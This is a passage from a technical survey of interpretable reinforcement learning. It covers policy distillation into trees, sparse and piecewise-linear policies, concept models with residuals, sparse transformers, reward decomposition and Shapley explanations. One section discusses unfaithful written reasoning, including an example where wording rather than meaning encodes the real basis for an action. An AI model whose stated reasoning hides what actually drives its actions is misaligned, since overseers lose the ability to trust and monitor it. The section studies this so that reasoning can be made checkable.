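VIPER and both program searches keep asking the network what it would do in new states. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, need only one set of recorded episodes. Their method, EXPLAIN, trains a linear policy $\pi_I$ to imitate an expert $\pi_E$, using a lower bound adapted from earlier work:

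$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_E) \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert \pi_I - \pi_E \rVert_\infty^2$$

The first term, $\mathbb{A}$, adds up the advantages of the copy's actions in the states the expert visits. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s) under the expert's policy, so it is negative when the action is worse than what the expert would do. The second term takes the state where the two policies differ most, adds up the differences between their action probabilities, and squares the sum.

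The advantage term solves the corridor task. Along the expert's path, going left at the door loses 30, while always going right loses nothing because the agent could still turn back. In a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which had nearly the same effect, Dispoto and colleagues also found that adding the advantage term to plain copying raised the average return and made the results more consistent.

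The guarantee is almost always too loose to rule anything out. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the second term is 495,000. If two deterministic policies differ in even one state, the squared distance is 4 and the bound allows a loss of about 2 million, although no return can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound falls below 100 only if the differences in action probabilities add up to less than about 0.014 in every state. The algorithm also does not optimise this bound directly. It averages the distance over recorded states instead of taking the maximum, and in the experiments this average had a weight of 0.01 or 0.001.

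EXPLAIN did produce a readable linear policy in a financial trading task. The policy showed that the agent mostly followed one rule: buy when the best bid was for more units than the best offer, and sell when it was for fewer. This rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

### When the best copy is a bad policy

Dispoto and colleagues look for the linear policy most like the expert, and they point out that this is not the same as the best linear policy. The difference can be extreme. Kohler and colleagues demonstrate it in the four-cell grid, where every action is optimal in the goal. Suppose the expert goes right in the left column, down from the top-right cell and left in the goal. This policy is optimal, but it uses three actions, and a tree with one test has only two leaves. With γ = 0.99 and equally likely starting cells, two possible trees compare as follows:

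| Tree | Agreement with the expert, by discounted time | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| If x is at most 1, go right, otherwise left | 99.5% | 49.75 |
| If x is at most 1, go right, otherwise down | 1.0% | 99.00 |

The expert spends 99% of its time in the goal, so the tree that matches it most often goes left there. The same leaf covers the top-right cell, so the agent also goes left from that cell and moves back and forth along the top row forever. Running this tree and recording the expert's action in each state it visits doesn't help plain copying. The tree spends about half its time in the goal and only a quarter in the top-right cell, so going left still matches more of the recorded actions.

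Exact Q-values would solve this problem for VIPER, because all actions in the goal would have equal value and the goal's weight would be zero. But the experiments used learned Q-values, and both DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often when the expert broke ties by always choosing the first listed action. This is probably because the learned values in the goal were not exactly equal. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

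The grid has eight optimal deterministic policies, and a tree with one test can represent two of them. All eight earn the same reward, so the reward does not push a network toward either of those two.

Vos and Verwer found the same weakness on larger tasks. When they limited the size of the trees, VIPER did significantly worse than direct optimisation, partly because it used tests on states that the finished tree never reached. Larger trees reduce the problem but are harder to read. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and most of their trees performed about as well as the networks. The trees did far worse than the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but better on LunarLander. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses a tree with about 1,800 tests for each agent. It measures the quality of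 the copy by plain agreement, which ranks the two trees in the grid in the wrong order.

### What a bound stated in advance would need

Before training a network, a designer wants to know whether a readable copy of it will be good enough. The designer can calculate VIPER's $\varepsilon_N$ and EXPLAIN's two terms only after training the network, and PROPEL's theorem does not show how good the best program is.

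Part of an advance bound can come from the task itself. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always undo a wrong move within m steps. A wrong move then costs at most m + 1, the reward for the steps spent leaving and coming back. This limits what Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter, the most that one wrong action can cost. If the copy spends a share ε of its discounted time in states where its action is not optimal, adding up these costs gives

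$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \frac{(m+1)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In the grid, m is 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 2 out of 100, whereas the earlier bound of ε/(1 − γ)² allowed a loss of 100. A designer could work out m from a map or a robot's mechanics.

Bounding ε for the best tree of a given size is harder. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines a related quantity, the lowest probability, among all policies in the class, of departing from the expert at some point in an episode. But this counts harmless departures too. In the corridor, always going right departs from the expert on the first step of every episode, yet loses only 0.5 out of 30. The designer needs to know whether a small tree can avoid the mistakes that cause large losses, which is the earlier question of whether a good small policy exists.

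Even then, the copying method has to find the tree no matter which optimal policy the network learns. One remedy would be to record every action that loses less than some tolerance, instead of only the network's choice, and allow the tree to output any of them. In the grid, "down" would then be acceptable throughout the right column. This remedy requires accurate Q-values, and fitting the best small tree to such records is still a hard search problem.

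*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies imitation from fixed records when the expert lies outside the policy class. It suggests that, in the worst case, a computationally efficient algorithm is unlikely to avoid multiplying the class's unavoidable error by a factor proportional to the episode's length. It is an open problem whether methods that keep querying the expert, as VIPER does, can avoid this limit.

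## Keeping a neural network but restricting its structure

Small decision trees can do far worse than neural networks at controlling simulated robots, where the agent has to set the force in several joints at once. Some designers therefore keep a network in the finished agent but restrict its structure so that people can read at least part of it.

### Why nobody can list the pieces of an ordinary network

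Many policy networks are already made of linear rules. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In any state, some neurons are on, with positive outputs, and the rest are off and output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function, so the force in each joint is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. When the pattern changes, the weights usually change too.

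The difficulty is the number of patterns. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, cite a result that a network with one input and two layers of 64 neurons can have more than 4,000 linear pieces. The maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. Cohan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that trained policies have far fewer pieces than this maximum, and that the number is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. Even so, their agents crossed tens of thousands of boundaries between pieces in a single episode of HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run.

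That count includes pieces that the agent only passes through between one time step and the next. Wabartha and Pineau counted only the pieces that set an action in a similar running task, and found about 950 different ones in 1,000 steps. Listing the rule for each piece would describe the agent exactly, but nearly every rule would apply only once.

Using a smaller network does not solve the problem. In the same running task, small networks needed at least 200 pieces per episode to reach a return of 700, and those that used fewer than 100 barely passed 600. Larger networks reached about 800.

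### A few linear rules and a neural selector

Wabartha and Pineau's design, the HyperCombinator, fixes the number of linear rules in advance. One part of it, the selector, is a neural network that picks one of K sub-policies for the current state. The sub-policy then computes the action:

$$\pi(s) = \mu\big(\theta_{a(s)} \cdot s\big)$$

Here $a(s)$ is the selector's choice, $\theta_k$ holds the weights of sub-policy $k$, and $\mu$ converts the result into a permitted action. The selector makes all-or-nothing choices and is trained with a straight-through estimator, as SYMPOL's trees are. Training can collapse onto a single sub-policy, so it includes a bonus for using all the sub-policies.

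They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a collection of simulated control tasks.

| Policy | Average score | Tasks where it scored at most 3% below the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 sub-policies | 0.81 | 57% |
| 64 sub-policies | 0.85 | 78% |
| Ordinary network | 0.87 | |

Using eight linear rules therefore lowered the average score by about 7%. The loss was greater in four mazes, where a four-legged robot had to learn both to walk and to find its way. With 64 sub-policies, the robot did well in all four mazes, but with eight it reliably solved only the simplest. All versions needed more experience than the ordinary network and failed more often.

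The short list of sub-policies makes behaviour easier to follow. In one maze, the agent alternated between two sub-policies to walk straight and between two others to turn. It began with the turning pair, and a video showed that it had started facing the wrong way.

But a sub-policy only explains what the agent does after the selector has picked it. In the four-cell grid, an optimal agent needs just two sub-policies, "always go right" and "always go down". Neither shows whether the agent goes right because of its column or its row, since only the selector contains that information. If a task has a short list of actions, a designer can give each action its own constant sub-policy, and an unrestricted selector can then produce any deterministic policy. Requiring readable sub-policies therefore rules out no deterministic policy in such a task. It does restrict a robot, whose joint forces must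 always follow one of the eight formulas.

In the control tasks, the selector had three layers of 1,024 neurons, which gave it more than two million weights. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their agent does not fully answer why it took an action. A feature can have a weight of zero in the chosen sub-policy and still be the reason the selector chose that sub-policy. Finding which features guarantee the choice requires answering a query about a multilayer network, and this query is coNP-complete in the worst case.

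### Making the selector linear too

Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, replace the neural selector with a linear one. Their router gives each of eight linear controllers a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and the controller with the highest score sets the action:

$$\pi(s) = \theta_{m}\, s, \qquad m = \arg\max_j \; \Theta_j \cdot s$$

Eight scores divide the states into at most eight regions with flat boundaries. Each region is convex, so a controller cannot apply in two separate places. The HyperCombinator does not have this limit, because its selector can choose the same sub-policy wherever it is useful.

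Queries about the choice of controller become easy to answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether the current values of certain features guarantee that controller 3 is chosen when the other features can vary independently within known ranges. A program compares controller 3 with each of the seven other controllers, setting every varying feature to the value that most favors the alternative. If controller 3 is chosen in every comparison, the current values of the fixed features are a sufficient reason for the choice.

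Picking the reference point nearest to the state produces the same kind of regions, because the difference between the squared distances to two points is linear in the state. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* uses reference points in policies copied from trained networks. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, one run produced just three linear functions, and a reader can see where the force changes direction. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) takes its reference points from states in recorded trajectories, which makes them easier to picture, but it blends several experts instead of choosing one.

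Vincze and colleagues tested SMOSE on six simulated robots, with ten training runs of a million steps each. The networks in the table also learned with SAC. Higher scores are better.

| Task | SMOSE | Network of about the same size | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
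| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 |

SMOSE scores about 3% lower than the large network on Walker2d and 38% lower on both Ant and HalfCheetah. It scores higher on Hopper, but by less than the variation between runs. Part of the gap comes from SMOSE's smaller size, since on HalfCheetah it is only 19% behind a network with about as many parameters. SMOSE also beat earlier readable methods on five of the six tasks, but that comparison is rough. Vincze and colleagues estimated the earlier scores from published plots, and they list exactly the same score for one method on two different robots.

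Being able to inspect every part of this policy does not make it easy to understand. The HalfCheetah policy has 1,872 parameters and uses 360 of them for each decision. Vincze and colleagues explain all eight controllers for Reacher, in which a two-joint arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. One controller takes over when the fingertip is well above the target, which is easy to understand. But several controllers contain terms that push the fingertip away from the target. The researchers suggest that one of these builds momentum for the next controller, but nobody can confirm that from the weights alone. Even their own explanation of one controller gives two weights the opposite signs from those in their chart of the weights.

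They also fit decision trees to the router's choices to make those choices easier to read. The router still makes the choices, so the trees are post-hoc explanations and can be wrong.

### Penalising violations or making them impossible

Both designs restrict the agent through its architecture. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues compare this route with a more flexible one, which is to penalise violations during training. For their three symmetries, the penalised objective has the form

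$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda_1 q_1(\theta) + \lambda_2 q_2(\theta) + \lambda_3 q_3(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The other terms measure how much the model's concepts differ from the user's, how much the output depends on anything besides the concepts, and how far the model departs from the permitted ways of combining them. The weights λ increase as long as a violation persists.

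This works with any network but guarantees nothing, because the program only measures violations on the training data. Suppose an agent's only concept in the grid is "left column". It always starts in the top-left cell and goes right and then down, so it never visits the bottom-left cell. The second penalty only tests small changes to the input, so it can be zero in every cell the agent visits even if the network would act completely differently in the bottom-left cell than in the top-left one. This is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, because any change to the policy can take the agent to new states.

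The alternative is to build the constraint into the architecture, which Barbiero and colleagues call constraint compilation. If the part of the network that picks the action receives only "left column" as input, the agent must do the same thing in both left-hand cells, whether or not it has visited them. In Barbiero and colleagues' controlled experiments, penalties enforced the symmetries only approximately and only on data like the training data, while compiled constraints also held on other data.

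The guarantee covers what the output depends on and how the model combines the concepts, but not what the concepts mean. Barbiero and colleagues do propose an architecture for meaning, which calculates a direction such as "more round" from pairs of examples that people have ranked. This can fix the order of those pairs, but not of every pair the model might later be given. They acknowledge that all the concept-based models they compare, including their own, rely on a training penalty for meaning. A compiled model can therefore still have leakage or misnamed concepts.

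### Adding back what the concepts leave out

A model that uses only concepts cannot use any other information in the input. Barbiero and colleagues state this as a chain of inequalities,

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z)$$

where Z is the input, C the concepts, Y the correct output and Ŷ the model's prediction. Each quantity is the number of bits that one variable reveals about Y. To recover the missing information, they add an unrestricted network, the residual r, to the readable part F:

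$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$$

They want the residual, r, to meet two conditions. Isolation means that r does not affect how the readable part, F, learns, so switching r off leaves exactly the model that training F alone would have produced. The program achieves this by training F on its own errors and training r to correct F, without passing any adjustments back to F. Consistency means that changing a concept by hand has the same effect on the full model's scores as on F's.

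An agent can meet both conditions while its readable part predicts the wrong action. In the version of the grid with a wall between the bottom-left cell and the goal, the agent has to go up from the bottom left. Suppose the readable part gives "right" a score of 2 and "up" a score of 0 throughout the left column. In the bottom-left cell, the residual adds 3 to "up", so the agent correctly goes up. The readable part still scores "right" higher, so someone who relies on it will mispredict the agent's action in the only cell where the wall matters.

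A designer could rule this out by limiting the residual. If the residual can change each score by at most b, it cannot change the action when the readable part's best score exceeds its second-best by more than 2b. In those states the readable part fully explains the action. In other states, the agent could warn the user that the readable part might not fully explain it.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea on small language models trained on simple children's stories. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is split between at each step. With concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual removed most of this difference, and their own design came closest to the ordinary model. When they switched its residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the concepts-only model.

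The concepts still influenced the full model. Changing a concept by hand had about twice as much effect as in a model with an unrestricted residual, and setting a group of related concepts to 1 made the associated words more than twice as likely.

The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design", but its results do not support such a strong claim. According to the abstract, the interpretable models match ordinary ones, but in the experiment they closed only most of the gap. More importantly, most of the improvement came from the residual, which nobody can read. The full model's output also depends on more than its concepts, so the model breaks the second symmetry even though the readable part inside it does not. The experiment supports the claim that a designer can add an opaque part without damaging a readable one. The inequalities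 show that a completely readable model must lose accuracy whenever its concepts leave out something relevant.

The evidence also does not carry over directly to agents trained by reward. The language models learned from the same fixed set of stories with or without a residual. But an agent's actions determine its training data, so the residual can affect how the readable part learns by taking the agent to different states, even if no adjustments flow back. A designer could prevent this by training the readable part on its own experience and freezing it before training the residual.

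Switching the residual off is also riskier for an agent. In the grid with the wall, the readable part alone would keep trying to move right into the wall and earn nothing starting from the bottom-left cell, where the full agent earns about 97. The HyperCombinator and SMOSE show that compiled restrictions can work with reward, but both lose some performance.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

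Researchers can also restrict a network by removing connections instead of adding concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one in a thousand weights were nonzero. The models were transformers, as most current language models are. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on.

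The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

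Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made those mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size, because the prediction could have failed.

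The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both problems. People also have to do much of the interpretation by hand. The researchers interpreted three circuits this way, and each took about a day and covers only one narrow task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests a way to cover more of a network, because it finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time.

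Limiting how many neurons are active may take fewer resources than limiting how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, only eight of which could be active at a time. To test whether the neurons had clear meanings, they asked another language model to describe what activates a neuron and then predict from that description when it would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide as the ordinary model's. Across their models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same accuracy.

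These models all learned to predict text rather than earn reward. Wabartha and Pineau ran the closest test on an agent, with less encouraging results. They added a penalty that pushes a policy's weights towards zero. With a large network, one setting gave a return of 815 but still about 917 linear pieces per episode, and a penalty ten times stronger reduced the return to almost nothing. Their method was much cruder than Gao and colleagues', and they counted linear pieces instead of looking for circuits. The amount of computation might also matter less for robots, because the large HalfCheetah network in the SMOSE experiments has only about 73,000 parameters.

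### When written reasoning is the explanation

A language model can also be a reinforcement learning agent. Its state is the text it has received, its action is an answer or a command, and its reward may depend on whether the answer is correct. Many such models write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like an explanation built into the agent.

It would be one if the action depended on the input only through the text, read with its ordinary meaning. For an input s, a written text T and an action a, the first half of this condition is

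$$P(a \mid s, T) = P(a \mid T)$$

This makes the text a kind of concept bottleneck. The second half requires the text to describe the situation correctly and to support the action for someone who reads it normally.

The second half matters because wording can carry information that the meaning does not. In the grid with the wall, suppose a model writes "I am in the left column" in the top-left cell and "I'm in the left column" in the bottom-left cell. It then moves right if it wrote the first sentence and up if it wrote the second. The action depends only on the text, and both sentences are true, but no ordinary reader could tell from them why the actions differ.

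The design of an ordinary language model does not ensure that it meets the first half, because the model can still use the input while it writes its answer. A designer could build this half in by passing the text to a second copy of the model that never sees the input. Having another program rephrase the text first would remove signals such as the contraction. Neither step would make the text true, so someone would still have to check it against the situation.

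Ordinary models may be far from meeting the condition. In the test mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 out of 1 for dependence on information outside its reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues see this as support for earlier reports of unfaithful reasoning (Turpin et al., 2023; Barez et al., 2025). However, the score reflects only very small changes to the input, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The measure also does not test whether the text means what it appears to mean, so even a low score would not show that the reasoning is faithful.

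Whether the written reasoning affects the answer probably depends on the task. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, though they may not be in a form people can read. If the problem is easy, the model can work out the answer directly from the input, and a reward for correct answers is then the same whether or not the text caused the answer.

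## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

The one-test tree shows that the agent goes right from the top-left cell of the grid, but not the purpose of that move. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to what someone intended.

A Q-value adds up the rewards the agent expects after an action, so it does not show which outcomes those rewards come from. Yau and colleagues argue that Q-values are not in general enough to recover the expected future after training, so the agent has to record it during training.

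### Two grids with the same values

Their proof uses a small task in which the agent first chooses between two branches. Each branch can end in a reward of 2, so the starting state is worth 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take.

The four-cell grid gives an even clearer case. In a second version of the grid, the actions "right" and "down" swap effects in the top-left cell only, so "right" moves the agent down and "down" moves it right.

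| Action in the top-left cell | Q-value in both grids | Next cell, first grid | Next cell, second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 98.01 | top right | bottom left |
| Down | 98.01 | bottom left | top right |
| Up or left | 97.03 | top left | top left |

The other three cells work the same way in both grids, so the two tasks share every Q-value. If the agent breaks the tie by going right, it passes through the top-right cell in the first grid and the bottom-left cell in the second. A method that uses only the Q-values has to describe the same future for both grids, so it will be wrong about one of them.

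Yau and colleagues state a broader theorem, that post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any MDP with several optimal policies, but their example does not show this. Someone with a map of the grid can follow the agent's best actions and list every cell it will visit. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) uses this approach. A user might ask why the agent moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then going up. The method builds a second policy that does what the user suggested, simulates both policies and compares the results.

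However, a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Their record showed that this agent overestimated the risk that another card would take it over 21, which explained why it stopped drawing so early. Simulating its play with a fair deck would not have revealed the mistake.

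### Recording the future during training

Their record, which they call a belief map and write H, stores a table for every state and action. The table lists how often the agent expects to take each action in each state from then on, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the record:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

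α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The update is the ordinary Q-learning update with this table in place of the reward.

In the first grid, the finished record for going right from the top-left cell has three entries: 1 for that move, 0.99 for going down from the top-right cell, and 98.01 for going down in the goal. In the second grid, the 0.99 is for going right from the bottom-left cell instead. The record therefore distinguishes two futures that the Q-values do not.

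The record is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

In the grid, only the goal pays a reward, so the left-hand side is 98.01 × 1. Yau and colleagues prove that this condition holds after every update if H and Q both start at zero. Both sides then start equal, and each update moves them by the same fraction towards equal targets. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, so for blackjack they added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

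A record can be consistent without being accurate. At the start of training it predicts nothing, yet it agrees with Q-values of zero. The condition is also a poor test of a finished record. Moving the 0.99 from the top-right cell to the bottom-left cell would make the record wrong, but the sum would stay at 98.01 because neither cell gives a reward. The record can be trusted because the agent built it from the same experience as its Q-values, and with the same choice of next action.

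The record grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. A version of CartPole with 162 states and two actions needs about 105,000 numbers, and a taxi task with 500 states and six actions needs 9 million. For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues train one neural network for Q and another for H. The guarantee then fails because the networks start with random weights. Starting both at zero would not restore it, because training changes the two networks differently.

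### Splitting the value by type of reward

A list of future states can be too long to read. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, get a shorter explanation by splitting up the reward. Many reward functions are already sums of parts with obvious names, such as a bonus for landing and a cost for fuel. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each part c, and chooses its action by the total:

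$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose that an agent landing a spacecraft is deciding whether to fire its main engine, and has learned these values:

| Part of the reward | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −16 | +6 |
| Landing bonus | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| Speed penalty | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Fuel cost | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | 45 | 41 | +4 |

The last column shows why the agent fires the engine. When the reward has many parts, Juozapaitis and colleagues report only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 8. The crash penalty alone contributes 6, which is not enough, but adding the landing bonus brings the total to 11. The short explanation is that a lower risk of crashing and a better chance of landing together justify using the fuel.

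The parts of an agent's value have to describe the same future. An earlier method, designed to speed up learning, calculated each part as if the agent would next do whatever was best for that part. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small world with gold and treasure, where collecting the treasure ends the episode. The agent stood right below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because one part of its value was calculated as if it would get the gold later and another as if it would take the treasure.

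Their own method updates every part using the next action with the highest total. They prove that, if the values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Ties are a problem here too. Suppose one route brings 10 in gold and uses 2 in fuel, while another brings 9 and uses 1. Both are worth 8, so the correct value for gold depends on which route the agent takes, and the theorem does not determine which route that is.

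The split values can reveal faults that the total does not show. In a simulated moon landing, designers had tried to make learning easier by adding small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards determined nearly all of the agent's choices and that the crash penalty hardly mattered, even near the ground.

The reward in the four-cell grid has only one part, but it can still be split by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains the agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately. From the top-left cell, the predictions would be 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which shows that the reward begins after two moves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025)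 predicts the outcomes expected at each future step for the best action and its alternatives.

### Making the predictions choose the action

In the method of Yau and colleagues, the Q-values choose the action and the record only accompanies them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, put the predictions first. Their network predicts named features of the future, such as how much fuel the agent will use and whether it will land safely. A second function, C, then computes the Q-value from those predictions and nothing else:

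$$Q(s,a) = C\big(\hat{F}(s,a)\big)$$

The agent can prefer one action to another only if it predicts a different future for each. If C, the function that computes value from these predictions, is a weighted sum, the difference in value is the sum of the differences in the predictions, each multiplied by its weight. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the predicted features are the parts of the reward. If C is a neural network, Lin and colleagues average its gradient along the line between the two sets of predictions. This gives each feature a weight for that comparison, and the weighted differences still add up to the difference in value.

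The training procedure also helps the predictions keep their meaning. Reward is used to train only C, while the predictions learn only from what later happens. The agent therefore can't increase its reward by turning "fuel use" into a signal for something else, as a concept bottleneck trained on reward can. C could still exploit differences between predictions that are too small for a reader to notice.

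An explanation of this kind can correctly identify why an agent made a choice even when its prediction was wrong. If the agent fires its engine because it predicts a safe landing, that prediction is the reason it fired, even if it then crashes. Lin and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in tables, the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come as close to the truth as desired. The proof requires that the features carry enough information to compute each Q-value update and that the agent hold its learning targets fixed for long enough between changes. It does not cover their neural version.

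*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits values into parts in agents that have a separate actor and critic. These parts help a designer find faults in training, but they describe the critic's estimates, which the actor does not use to choose actions.

### Giving credit to features

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask how much each feature of the current state contributes. They use Shapley values, a method from 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine that the features become known one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change when it becomes known:

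$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

F is the set of all features, and v(C) is the quantity to be explained when only the features in C are known. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.
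- Linearity: if two quantities are combined in some proportion, so are their credits.
- Symmetry: two features that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- Nullity: a feature that never contributes gets no credit.

Beechey and colleagues apply the method to three quantities. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. The outcome is the return it gets if it has to act in this state without the missing features. The prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by someone watching.

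Their example is a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination equally fast. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. Every action costs 1 and arriving earns 10. The two features on each sign get equal credit:

| | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, credit per feature | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
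| Second junction, credit per feature | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign affects which way the car turns but not how well the trip goes, so it gets no credit for the outcome. At the second junction, a car with no information would turn at random and earn 4 on average instead of 9, and the two features share the difference of 5. The predictions are 8 and 9 at the two junctions, and their average is 8.5.

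A feature's credit for an outcome can differ greatly from its credit for predicting that outcome. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. No square helps to predict the result, so every square gets zero credit for the prediction. But if the opponent has two in a row, those two squares get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent would lose if it failed to see them.

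Anyone with access to the trained agent and its environment can apply this method. Calculating the credits for behaviour requires only the policy and how often the agent visits each state. The credits for outcomes also require the return the agent would get without some of the features, which Beechey and colleagues calculate from a model of the task or estimate by running the agent. The credits for predictions require an estimate of the return from each state. This does not contradict Yau and colleagues, because a credit of 2.5 for a feature of a road sign does not show where the car will go next.

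The results depend on how one fills in missing features. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the values that usually accompany the known features. This can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses. Suppose the agent in the grid starts only from the bottom-left or top-right cell, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Knowing y then predicts the action as well as knowing x does, so each gets a credit of 0.25, even though the tree never tests y. Filling in missing features without regard to the known ones gives x all the credit, but it can also mean evaluating the policy in states that cannot occur. Both versions satisfy the axioms, so the axioms do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

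An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the features. A four-by-four game of Minesweeper has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, and Beechey and colleagues describe it as close to the limit for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) offer a faster approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines a model of its environment, even if the agent kept no record during training. This seems to contradict the impossibility argument.

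Their agent takes a goal as an input along with the state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite, fully visible and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other. Someone who can only query the policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

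$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps.

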